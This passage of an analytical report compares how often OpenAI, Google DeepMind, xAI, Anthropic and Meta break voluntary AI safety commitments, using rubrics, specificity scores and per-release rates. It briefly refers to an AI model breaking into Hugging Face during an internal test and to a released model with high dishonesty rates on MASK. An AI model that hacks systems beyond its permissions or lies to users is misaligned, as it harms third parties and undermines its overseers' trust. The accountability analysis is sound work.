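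*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the seventh commitment covers "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", and each of those four became an indicator.

A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had met that indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each.

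OpenAI got 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), Anthropic 24 (80.0%), Google 23 (76.7%) and Meta 20 (66.7%). One indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and one more separates Anthropic from Google. The two scorers at first disagreed on an average of about seven indicators per company, so the order of the top three depends on a few judgment calls.

A missing point also doesn't necessarily mean a breach, because most of the eight commitments don't oblige a company to publish evidence. None of OpenAI's five missing points could go into the ledger as a breach on this evidence alone.

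The scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, when the relevant models were OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The ledger starts later, so none of its events affected the scores. The researchers released their search scripts and every score with its justification, so anyone could rescore the companies on their 2026 models.

### The same scores, counted differently

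With the released scores, readers can leave out or combine indicators and see whether the ranking changes. The first row below gives the study's own totals. The other rows are calculated for this report from the study's scores.

| Which promises count | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 indicators | 25 (83.3%) | 24 (80.0%) | 23 (76.7%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Without the 4 on watermarking | 21 (80.8%) | 20 (76.9%) | 19 (73.1%) | 16 (61.5%) |
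| Without the 4 vaguest | 22 (84.6%) | 22 (84.6%) | 19 (73.1%) | 17 (65.4%) |
| Without the 3 on society's challenges | 23 (85.2%) | 24 (88.9%) | 21 (77.8%) | 18 (66.7%) |
| Bug bounties as one promise (29 in all) | 24 (82.8%) | 23 (79.3%) | 23 (79.3%) | 20 (69.0%) |
| Only the 7 on public reporting | 5 (71.4%) | 7 (100%) | 6 (85.7%) | 5 (71.4%) |
| Commitments met in full, of 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

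Watermarking, which marks images and audio as AI-generated, is an obvious commitment to leave out. Anthropic makes no image or audio models, so the researchers gave it all four points by default, while OpenAI, Google and Meta earned theirs. Removing the four watermarking indicators for every company doesn't change the ranking. Removing them only for Anthropic, because the promise doesn't apply to it, gives Anthropic 20 of 26 (76.9%), practically tied with Google's 23 of 30 (76.7%).

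The researchers cite the seventh commitment as their clearest example of vagueness because it is unclear what would count as satisfactory protection of children. They awarded a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point on children for its partnerships with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Without the four indicators from this commitment, Anthropic ties with OpenAI, and Google loses the most because it had earned all four.

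In the eighth commitment, companies agree to support research on problems such as climate change and cancer, support the training of students and workers, and help citizens understand AI. Anthropic got none of the three points for it. Because this commitment is mostly not about safety, there is a good case for dropping those points from a comparison of safety promises, which would put Anthropic in the lead.

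Public reporting is the one commitment where silence counts as a failure, because the companies promised to publish. On its seven indicators, Anthropic has a full score and OpenAI ties with Meta for last. The researchers found that OpenAI's report on o1 covered several safety challenges but gave no comprehensive account of the model's limitations, and that OpenAI's policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones. OpenAI could reply that it promised to report only "significant limitations in performance" that affect appropriate use, not to give a comprehensive account. Even so, this row comes closest to a breach rate, and it differs most from the headline scores.

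Meta is last in every row, or tied for last. The order of the other three depends on what counts.

### Where one promise ends

The row on bug bounties comes from a small problem in how the study split the fourth commitment. In that commitment, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A company that does either has kept the promise. The study scored the two options as separate indicators, and its quotation of the second leaves out the "or". Google and Meta had each extended an existing program without starting a new one, so each lost a point for a promise it had kept. If the two indicators are merged, Google ties with Anthropic. The number of commitments met in full, shown in the last row of the table, would rise from 2 to 3 for Google and from 1 to 2 for Meta.

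Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is a similar case. The White House text lists risks for testers to consider "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", but the study required coverage of the whole list, and Google and Meta each lost a point for gaps. The 30 indicators also omit at least one promise, the one in the first commitment to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures in public reports.

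A workable rule is to treat two commitments as separate if a company could keep one and break the other. This rule handles the bug bounties correctly, but it doesn't limit how finely a commitment can be divided. A company could test for biological risks but not cyber risks, or test one model but not the next, so testing each model for each risk would count as a separate commitment.

Breaches must be counted in the same unit as commitments. If Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a breach, Google broke one of eight commitments, or 12.5%. If the unit is indicators, the delay held back up to seven things that Google had promised to report, so the rate could be as high as 7 of 30, or 23%. Dividing one event from the ledger by 30 indicators would mix the units and give 3%. This mistake is easy to make because ledgers usually list events and rubrics list clauses.

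### Splitting a company's own framework

Commitments in safety frameworks are harder to count because each company writes its own framework. METR quotes each company's explanation of its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. These passages are the most comparable parts of the five documents. They date from December 2025, and Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

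OpenAI's passage shows how far a count can stretch. The company undertakes to do five things:

- reduce the risks of a model at the High level sufficiently before deploying it;
- have security controls for a High model while developing it;
- have safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level;
- maintain a threat model, an account of how severe harm could come about, and set thresholds to match;
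- have its Safety Advisory Group review and approve each threat model.

Someone counting coarsely could call all of this one commitment, to match protections to capabilities. Someone counting finely would notice that OpenAI tracks three kinds of risk (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and could keep any of the five undertakings for one kind while breaking it for another. That makes 15. The same two methods give these totals for the other companies:

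| Company | Coarse count | Fine count | What the fine count multiplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1 | 15 | 5 undertakings × 3 risks |
| Anthropic | 1 | 6 | Stronger deployment measures and stronger security × 3 risks |
| Meta | 1 | 4 | Stopping development and applying listed measures × 2 risks |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | Nothing: the passage only defines the thresholds |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | Nothing: it describes procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

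Two of OpenAI's ledger entries concern its framework: GPT-5.3-Codex and the break-in at Hugging Face. Dividing by the coarse count gives a rate of 2.0, which can't be a share of promises broken because it is greater than 1. Dividing by the fine count gives 0.13. Google and xAI each have one entry that concerns a framework, but no rate can be calculated for them because the count of commitments in each company's passage is zero. Both companies make firm promises elsewhere in their documents, such as Google's on new evaluations and xAI's on limiting dishonesty. The zeros come from the choice of passage, and any short extract could mislead in the same way.

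Each of the five frameworks names the areas of risk it covers, and METR lists them side by side. If each area counts as one promise, to act when a model becomes dangerous in that area, the number of areas can serve as the denominator for all five companies. The coarse count below uses the areas as METR lists them. The fine count separates every type of weapon a company names, so "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" counts as four areas.

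| Company | Coarse count | Fine count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 |

xAI makes fewer promises than OpenAI on the coarse count but more on the fine count, because it groups cyberattacks with four types of weapon under the heading of malicious use. The other four companies list cyber risks separately. If xAI had done the same, its coarse count would be 3. A coarse count therefore depends on how a company arranges its headings, which doesn't indicate how much it has promised.

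### The rates that result

The next table divides entries in the broad count by these denominators. The first two rows count only entries about a framework (two for OpenAI and one each for Google and xAI). The later rows also count entries about safety reports, so they use the whole broad count (four for OpenAI, two for Google and one for xAI) and add the shared lists to the denominator. For every company except xAI, the White House list adds eight commitments on the coarse count or 30 indicators on the fine one. The Seoul list, which all five companies signed, adds another eight. The table omits the G7 code because companies did not sign it in the same way. All of the rates were calculated for this reference.

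| Denominator | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Worst to best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own framework, coarse | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/2 = 0.50 | OpenAI, xAI, Google |
| Own framework, fine | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/6 = 0.17 | OpenAI, xAI, Google |
| Framework and White House list, coarse | 4/11 = 0.36 | 2/13 = 0.15 | 1/2 = 0.50 | xAI, OpenAI, Google |
| Framework and White House list, fine | 4/34 = 0.12 | 2/38 = 0.05 | 1/6 = 0.17 | xAI, OpenAI, Google |
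| Framework, White House and Seoul lists, coarse | 4/19 = 0.211 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 1/10 = 0.100 | OpenAI, xAI, Google |

Anthropic and Meta have denominators but no entries, so they have no rate or rank. On the strict count, only xAI has an entry, so its rate is the highest whichever denominator is used.

The splitting rule changes the gaps between the companies' rates more than it changes the companies' order. OpenAI's rate is a third higher than xAI's in the first row and three times as high in the second, though both rows cover the same conduct and documents.

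Counting the White House list makes xAI the worst of the three, since OpenAI and Google each gain eight promises and xAI gains none. A defender of the rate would say this is right, because xAI took on less and broke a larger share of it. That argument is weaker if the White House promises were easy to keep, and some plainly were. All 16 signatories got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their models can do. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government consortium.

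With the Seoul list included, OpenAI is worst again, and the gap between xAI and Google almost disappears.

### The September 2026 accord as a common list

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could provide a newer common denominator. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed for their companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended but did not sign. xAI is missing from the 2023 list, but the accord makes it possible to compare xAI with the other four on promises to the White House.

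The text is a single page, and even that raises the splitting problem. It has four layers, so a coarse count gives four commitments. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the layers at length, and a fine count of them comes to nine:

- In the first layer, companies undertake to monitor their models' capabilities, to monitor their alignment, and to keep them from hacking (3).
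- In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and sees that problems get fixed (2).
- In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls (1).
- In the fourth, an independent board committee oversees all of this and makes sure that problems get fixed (2).
- The companies also agree to meet regularly to work on safety standards (1).

Adding the four layers to the last row of the previous table lowers every rate, to 0.174 for OpenAI, 0.080 for Google and 0.071 for xAI. xAI now ranks better than Google, having moved from second worst to third worst by signing a document that its rivals also signed. The ledger closed a month before the signing, so no company's recorded breaches changed. The fine count of nine gives the same order.

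A common denominator is useful only if outsiders can also count the breaches, and some of the accord's layers are much easier to check than others. The board committee is the easiest, because it either exists or doesn't, and a company can publish its members. Whether those members are independent is more open to argument.

Outsiders can check the external audit if the company names its auditor. But the accord sets no testing standard, so a company could give its auditor a narrow brief and still claim to have kept the promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats the freedom to choose an auditor as a strength because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. That may be so, but this freedom also makes it hard to compare one company's audit with another's.

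The internal team will probably be hard to verify. The accord uses the verb "empower", as does the 2023 list, where Wang and colleagues tried to score it. They looked for documents in which a company identified a trust and safety team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, got the point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not, though they may well have had such teams. Whether a company or its critics should have to prove it is a separate question.

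The first layer has the clause most likely to produce a visible breach. Companies promise to have controls that ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's framework contains no such guarantee, which is partly why the Hugging Face break-in was hard to classify. If something similar happened now, critics could cite this clause, and the victim might report the intrusion even if the developer said nothing. The developer could still answer that it promised controls and had them, but they failed. On that reading, a break-in proves only that the controls were not good enough, and the case would go into the broad count.

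The accord doesn't settle who would decide between the two readings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Cato Institute raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish companies that break their promises, because they made them in public. Someone other than the company and its critics would then have ruled on whether a breach belongs in the numerator.

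## Adjusting for how specific each commitment is

Dividing breaches by commitments gives every promise equal weight. xAI's promise to deploy only models that lie less than half the time on MASK therefore counts as much as the promise of "advancing privacy" that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made in the 2023 White House list. xAI broke its promise with a single model release, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken the privacy promise, because the company could almost always point to some feature that helped.

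Vague promises lower a company's breach rate, because each one enlarges the denominator and almost never adds a breach. Weighting each promise by its specificity removes most of this effect and gives companies a reason to write exact promises. Wang and colleagues want governments to ask for such promises, and recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

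### A four-point scale

On the scale used here, a promise earns one point for each of four things:

- Action: the company commits itself, in firm language, to something that outsiders would recognize if they saw it.
- Trigger: the company names the condition that brings the duty into force, such as a test score or a capability level that its framework defines.
- Date: the company fixes when it must act, by a calendar day, an interval or a public event such as a model's release.
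- Evidence: the company names a number or a public document that would show whether it kept the promise.

The test for firm language comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain present-tense statements of practice highest, "aim to" and "intend to" below them, and "may" and "consider" lower still. Only language in the highest group earns the action point. Zhu decided against judging promises by their verbs alone, because most of the important changes in the frameworks concerned who must act, what the promise covers or what follows from a test result.

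The trigger is the "if" in an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these commitments a key part of safety frameworks. "Advancing privacy" scores 0 out of 4, and the MASK limit scores 4.

The next table scores three promises per company: one on dangerous models, one on how the company checks its models or itself, and one on what it tells others. The wording comes from the frameworks in force in autumn 2025, as quoted by METR, Zhu, Gallagher, AI Lab Watch or SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The scores are this report's own.

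| Company | Promise | Action | Trigger | Date | Evidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "Pause training" if a model matches one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Full assessment after "4x or more in Effective Compute" or six months of further tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | "Notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
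| OpenAI | No deployment of High models until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI finds them necessary and good testing "is available" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | "Release information" about test results for "major deployments" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
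| Google DeepMind | New evaluations after "a material increase in performance" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | "Aim" to tell governments if a model at a critical capability level poses a material risk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | "We will not release" a high-risk model externally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | Periodic exercises to work out how a model could cause harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
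| Meta | "We will update our Framework" in light of how released models behave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | Deploy only at "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | "Regularly review our adherence" to the framework | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | "May also provide" unredacted documents to outside testers or agencies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has 7 points out of 12, OpenAI and Meta 6 each, xAI 5 and Google 2.

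OpenAI's promise about High models is precise about timing but vague about the required level of safety. According to METR, OpenAI defines High for biology as meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. This definition sets when the promise applies, and a release is a public event. But OpenAI doesn't name anything that would show that the risks were "sufficiently minimized". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly says that the safeguards sections contain almost nothing about the level of assurance OpenAI wants, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

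Meta gets the point for its trigger for a similar reason, because it describes the scenarios it has in mind. In one, small groups with little skill can reliably carry out complex laboratory work on biological agents.

Anthropic's promise to reassess its models is one of three in the table that score 3, one point below the MASK limit. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic 100% for its promised testing frequency because no other company sets both a time interval and an amount of effective compute, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better algorithms. Yet none of Anthropic's three promises earns the evidence point. The public would not see a pause in training and might never see a notice to a government agency.

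Google loses points mainly because of its verbs. In version 2.0 of its framework, it promised that a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, "will be updated". In version 3.0, Google changed this to "may be updated", so the sentence no longer earns an action point.

Some of these scores are debatable. If "before release" didn't count as a date, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would each lose a point, though the order of the five companies would stay the same. Three sentences are also a small, nonrandom sample of a long document. In *Silent Revision*, two AI models that Zhu used as second coders matched the study's codes almost perfectly on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether the company had announced it. This suggests that readers with clear written rules can agree about changes in wording. However, no human coded independently of Zhu, so the check shows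 little about how well people would agree.

A score also applies to only one version of a promise. In June 2026, xAI replaced the MASK limit with acceptance criteria for each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". The new wording scores 1, down from 4. Under it, a model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate would not exceed any stated number. Zhu finds that revisions often remove the numbers from promises about triggers and thresholds. OpenAI's scores may also change soon because the company is rewriting its framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

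### Published rubrics

Published rubrics grade whole frameworks, so they measure breadth as well as specificity. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators. It suggests applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing what the others think.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google 20% and xAI 16%. The researchers estimate that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks.

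Their order resembles the one from the four-point scale, except that xAI falls below Google. The MASK limit can help xAI on only a few of the 65 criteria, and xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, which covers the safeguards a company promises to use. A rubric also lowers a company's score for promises it never made, whereas a specificity scale measures only how exact its existing promises are.

Different rubrics also score the same companies differently. METR's checklist gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks because it recorded whether each element was present, not how firmly the company had worded it. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit promises on modeling risks and monitoring released models.

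A high score on such a rubric doesn't show that a promise is good. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could define its thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They also conclude that current frameworks work better for a company's own learning than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

### What to do with vague promises

Any rate needs a rule for promises too vague to check. An analyst can leave them out, count them as unmet until the company shows that it met them, or count them as kept until someone shows that it broke them.

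The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two companies. Suppose outsiders know what happened to every exact promise made by two hypothetical companies, Firm C and Firm D, but to only a few of their vague ones.

| | Firm C | Firm D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact promises | 10, of which 2 broken | 4, of which 1 broken |
| Vague promises | 2, of which 1 shown to be met | 16, of which 2 shown to be met |
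| Share broken, leaving vague promises out | 2/10 = 20% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Share broken, vague promises unmet until shown to be met | 3/12 = 25% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Share broken, vague promises kept until shown to be broken | 2/12 = 17% | 1/20 = 5% |

Firm C looks better under the first two rules and much worse under the third, though both firms' conduct is the same in every row.

Leaving out the less specific commitments can also change the order of real scores. In the White House study, where missing evidence counts against a company, OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point. Without the seven indicators on societal risks and society's challenges, which are among the least specific on the list, OpenAI trails by two points.

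Counting a promise as unmet until the company shows otherwise puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that this is fair because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They think companies could probably publish more without hurting their finances, reputation or security. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments* similarly advises companies to announce good actions and, where relevant, demonstrate them.

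Some secrecy is legitimate. A company that described in detail how it catches insider threats would help the insiders, and it may not have the right to release what it has told a government. A company's own statements can also be weak evidence. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That description would probably be enough to count the promise as met, although an outsider can't tell from it whether reports lead to action.

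The ledger of breaches follows the usual standard for accusations, which counts a promise as kept until someone shows a breach. This protects companies from suspicion based only on their silence, but it also rewards them for staying silent. Firm D benefits in this way on 14 promises.

One compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on who can see the evidence. If a company promises to publish a report, anyone can look for it, so the critic should have to show that it is missing. If the company promises safeguards inside its own computing clusters, only the company can show that they exist, so it should have to do so.

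When even that is too hard to apply, it is better to give a range than to pick a rule. Firm C broke between 17% and 25% of its promises, and Firm D between 5% and 75%. Firm D's range is wider because it made many promises that nobody can check.

### What election researchers count as a pledge

Political scientists who study whether parties keep their promises mostly leave out vague statements. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed a party to a specific action or outcome and an observer could clearly determine whether that had happened. This definition includes a promise to cut a tax by two percentage points but excludes a promise to stand up for working families.

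If researchers count only testable pledges, they don't have to guess whether a party stood up for working families. However, the resulting rate doesn't show how much of the manifesto was untestable. A party that made two testable pledges and kept both would score 100%, even if it also made fifty untestable ones.

The test also excludes more promises in AI than in politics. If a government promises to hire 5,000 teachers, researchers can check budgets and official statistics even if the manifesto names no evidence. AI companies carry out many of their promises in private, so outsiders usually have to rely on evidence that the company agreed to produce. If a promise needs both the action and the evidence points to count as testable, only 3 of the 15 in the table qualify: OpenAI's on releasing test results, Meta's on updating its framework and xAI's MASK limit. Anthropic's three promises, which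 have the highest total, would all be excluded.

### Where the recorded breaches fall

If breaches of specific promises are more likely to be recorded, the promises in the ledger should be more specific than the rest. The next table scores them on the same scale. An entry that concerns two promises gets the higher of their scores.

| Ledger entry | Promise | Points earned | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
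| OpenAI, Deep Research | Report on models beyond the industry frontier | Action, trigger, evidence | 3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | Action, trigger, evidence | 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Report publicly on "advanced" systems | Action, evidence | 2 |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK limit | All four | 4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards before deploying a High model | Action, trigger, date | 3 |
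| Google, Deep Think | New evaluations after a material gain | Action | 1 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | Halt development at Critical; misalignment safeguards at High | Action, trigger | 2 |

The seven promises average 2.6 points, while the 12 promises in the earlier table with no breach on record average 1.5. This difference is consistent with the worry, and the only undisputed breach is of the only promise that has all four points.

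In several of the disputed cases, the company's defense relies on its promise lacking a specificity point. The promise behind the late reports lacks the point for a date, and the one behind Deep Think lacks the point for a trigger. GPT-5.3-Codex is an exception, because OpenAI disputed the trigger but two independent readers found the wording clear, so the promise keeps its trigger point. If a company could remove points by calling its own wording ambiguous, it could make any promise count as vaguer after breaking it.

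Part of the clustering arises because each ledger entry requires a named critic, and critics have more to say about exact promises. With only seven entries, changing one or two scores would also change the gap.

The pattern is much weaker across companies than across promises. Anthropic has the highest total for specificity and Meta ties for second, but neither has an entry in the ledger. The missing evidence points may explain Anthropic's record better than its conduct does. Its promises are clear about what it will do and when, but they give outsiders little to check.

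The ledger leaves out, for lack of a critic, a case that would strengthen the link for xAI. Stelling and colleagues supply that criticism. They accuse xAI of releasing Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. But when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, xAI had published only a draft of its framework, so it is doubtful that the promise was in force. If a draft counts, xAI's broad count rises to 2, level with Google's.

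### How weighting changes the order

Breaches, commitments or both can be weighted by specificity, and each choice produces a different ranking. The calculation below takes its denominators from Zhu's counts of the commitments in each framework, which include every promise from "must" down to "may". Zhu found 69 in Anthropic's version 2.2, 49 in Meta's version 1.1, 43 in xAI's framework of August 2025 and 39 in Google's version 3.0. The OpenAI count, 41, is for the older Beta version of its framework.

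Multiplying each company's number of commitments by its share of the 12 possible points gives a rough number of fully specific commitments. OpenAI has 6 of 12 points, so its 41 commitments become 20.5. Google's 39 become 6.5 and xAI's 43 become 17.9. The weight of a breach is its total divided by 4, so the MASK breach counts as 1 and the Deep Think case as 0.25. The rows with rates use only the entries about frameworks.

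| Method | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Worst to best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad count | 4 | 2 | 1 | OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| Broad count, breaches weighted | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | OpenAI, then Google and xAI tied |
| Rate, nothing weighted | 2/41 = 0.049 | 1/39 = 0.026 | 1/43 = 0.023 | OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| Rate, only commitments weighted | 2/20.5 = 0.098 | 1/6.5 = 0.154 | 1/17.9 = 0.056 | Google, OpenAI, xAI |
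| Rate, both weighted | 1.25/20.5 = 0.061 | 0.25/6.5 = 0.038 | 1/17.9 = 0.056 | OpenAI, xAI, Google |

Anthropic and Meta have no entries, so no method gives them a rank.

Google ranks worst of the three when only commitments are weighted (fourth row) and best when breaches are weighted too (fifth row). Its framework scores low for clarity, so its commitments count for less, but the promise it allegedly broke was also vague, so that breach counts for less. These rates depend heavily on the three sentences scored for each company. With two more points, Google would have the equivalent of 13 specific promises, and OpenAI would be worst in the fourth row again.

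### Whether weighting excuses precise companies

Weighting commitments by specificity, but not breaches, gives a company that drafts exact promises a larger denominator, so it can break as many promises as a vaguer rival and still have a lower breach rate. Someone harmed by a broken promise might reasonably ask why good drafting should count in the company's favor.

Weighting the breaches by specificity too removes the excuse but brings back the original problem. xAI's breach of its clearest promise then counts four times as much as Google's alleged breach of a vague one, so the measure penalizes xAI more for having written down a number.

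Both difficulties come from squeezing two judgments into one figure. How clearly a company promised and how often it broke its word are separate matters, and a comparison can report them side by side:

| Company | Clarity (of 12 points) | Strict count | Broad count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | No entry | No entry |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Meta | 6 | No entry | No entry |
| xAI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
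| Google DeepMind | 2 | 0 | 2 |

OpenAI's promises are clearer than Google's, but it has more alleged breaches. Neither measure offsets the other, and readers can decide which matters more. xAI does better than Google on clarity and on the broad count but worse on the strict count.

Keeping the numbers separate also makes it harder for companies to benefit from clear promises they don't keep. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring might encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. A company that did so and then ignored the promises would score higher on clarity, but its breaches would count in full in the columns beside it. The clarity column doesn't measure whether a promise protects anyone, though. xAI's MASK limit gets full marks there, but the watchdog that caught the breach thought the limit was nearly useless.

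## Breaches per model release

Dividing breaches by the number of commitments counts each promise as one chance to fail, but many safety promises apply again each time a company releases a model. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro required a public safety report, and its next major model required another. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* commits the company to publishing model cards "as part of all future model releases", so every later Claude model required one.

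A company that releases models often therefore has more chances to break a promise, just as a company with many promises does. Dividing breaches by releases corrects for the number of releases. A user of a new model can also use the result to estimate how likely it is that the company did the safety work it had promised for that model.

### Which breaches belong in the numerator

A release-linked commitment falls due when a company releases a model. Examples include promises to test the model before deployment, publish a system card, let outsiders test the model, and have safeguards ready at launch.

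Years would be a better denominator than releases for pledges on staffing or computing power, because these pledges apply continuously. Suppose a company promises a fifth of its computing power to safety research and delivers a tenth. It has broken one promise, whether it releases two models that year or twenty. Dividing by releases would give 0.5 breaches per release in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so the company could make the same breach look ten times smaller by releasing more models. If the shortfall also delays safety reports, the late reports count as separate breaches.

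A per-release count excludes two of the cases in Gallagher's article because neither commitment was solely about releasing models. xAI missed its framework deadline once, regardless of how many Grok models it released, and Anthropic's pledge to pause covered training as well as release.

Six of the seven ledger entries are tied to a model release. The exception is the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test and involved duties covering development and internal use. Excluding it lowers OpenAI's broad count from 4 to 3 and leaves Google's at 2 and xAI's at 1.

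Excluding the break-in is awkward because it is arguably the most serious event in the ledger. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, but a per-release rate doesn't capture a failure to do so. If a company kept its most dangerous model in-house for a year, that model would add nothing to the count of breaches or releases.

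### Three ways to count releases

Promises differ in which releases they cover, and three definitions roughly follow the wording of actual promises:

- **New flagships** are the models that advance a company's own best performance. The White House pledge on safety reports covers releases of about this kind, since it applies to models more powerful than the state of the art.
- **All new models** include small and specialized ones, provided that the public or ordinary customers can use them. Anthropic's promise of model cards and xAI's honesty limit were this broad.
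- **All models plus significant updates** also include new versions of an existing model, high-compute versions sold under their own name (such as OpenAI's Pro models) and major products built on a model, such as Deep Research. Google's promise of new evaluations after a material gain in performance reaches this far. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda to system cards for updated models, so OpenAI also treats some updates as needing a report.

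A model counts as a flagship here if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same company on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. This definition doesn't depend on how companies market their models. If several models from one company qualify on the same day, they count as one. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) examined five models from these companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4), and all five qualify.

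The dates and scores come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. They cover February 2025 to mid-June 2026, about eleven weeks less than the ledger, but no release-linked entry falls in the missing weeks. Data for three xAI models (Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1) comes from other sources. The totals are this reference's own counts. They are minimums because Epoch's data covers only models with benchmark results, and companies also release others.

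| Company | New flagships | All new models | All models plus significant updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | **6**: o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | **17**: adds GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 (three sizes), o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini and nano, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 mini and nano | **23**: adds five Pro versions and Deep Research |
| Anthropic | **9**: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | **12**: adds Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | **12** |
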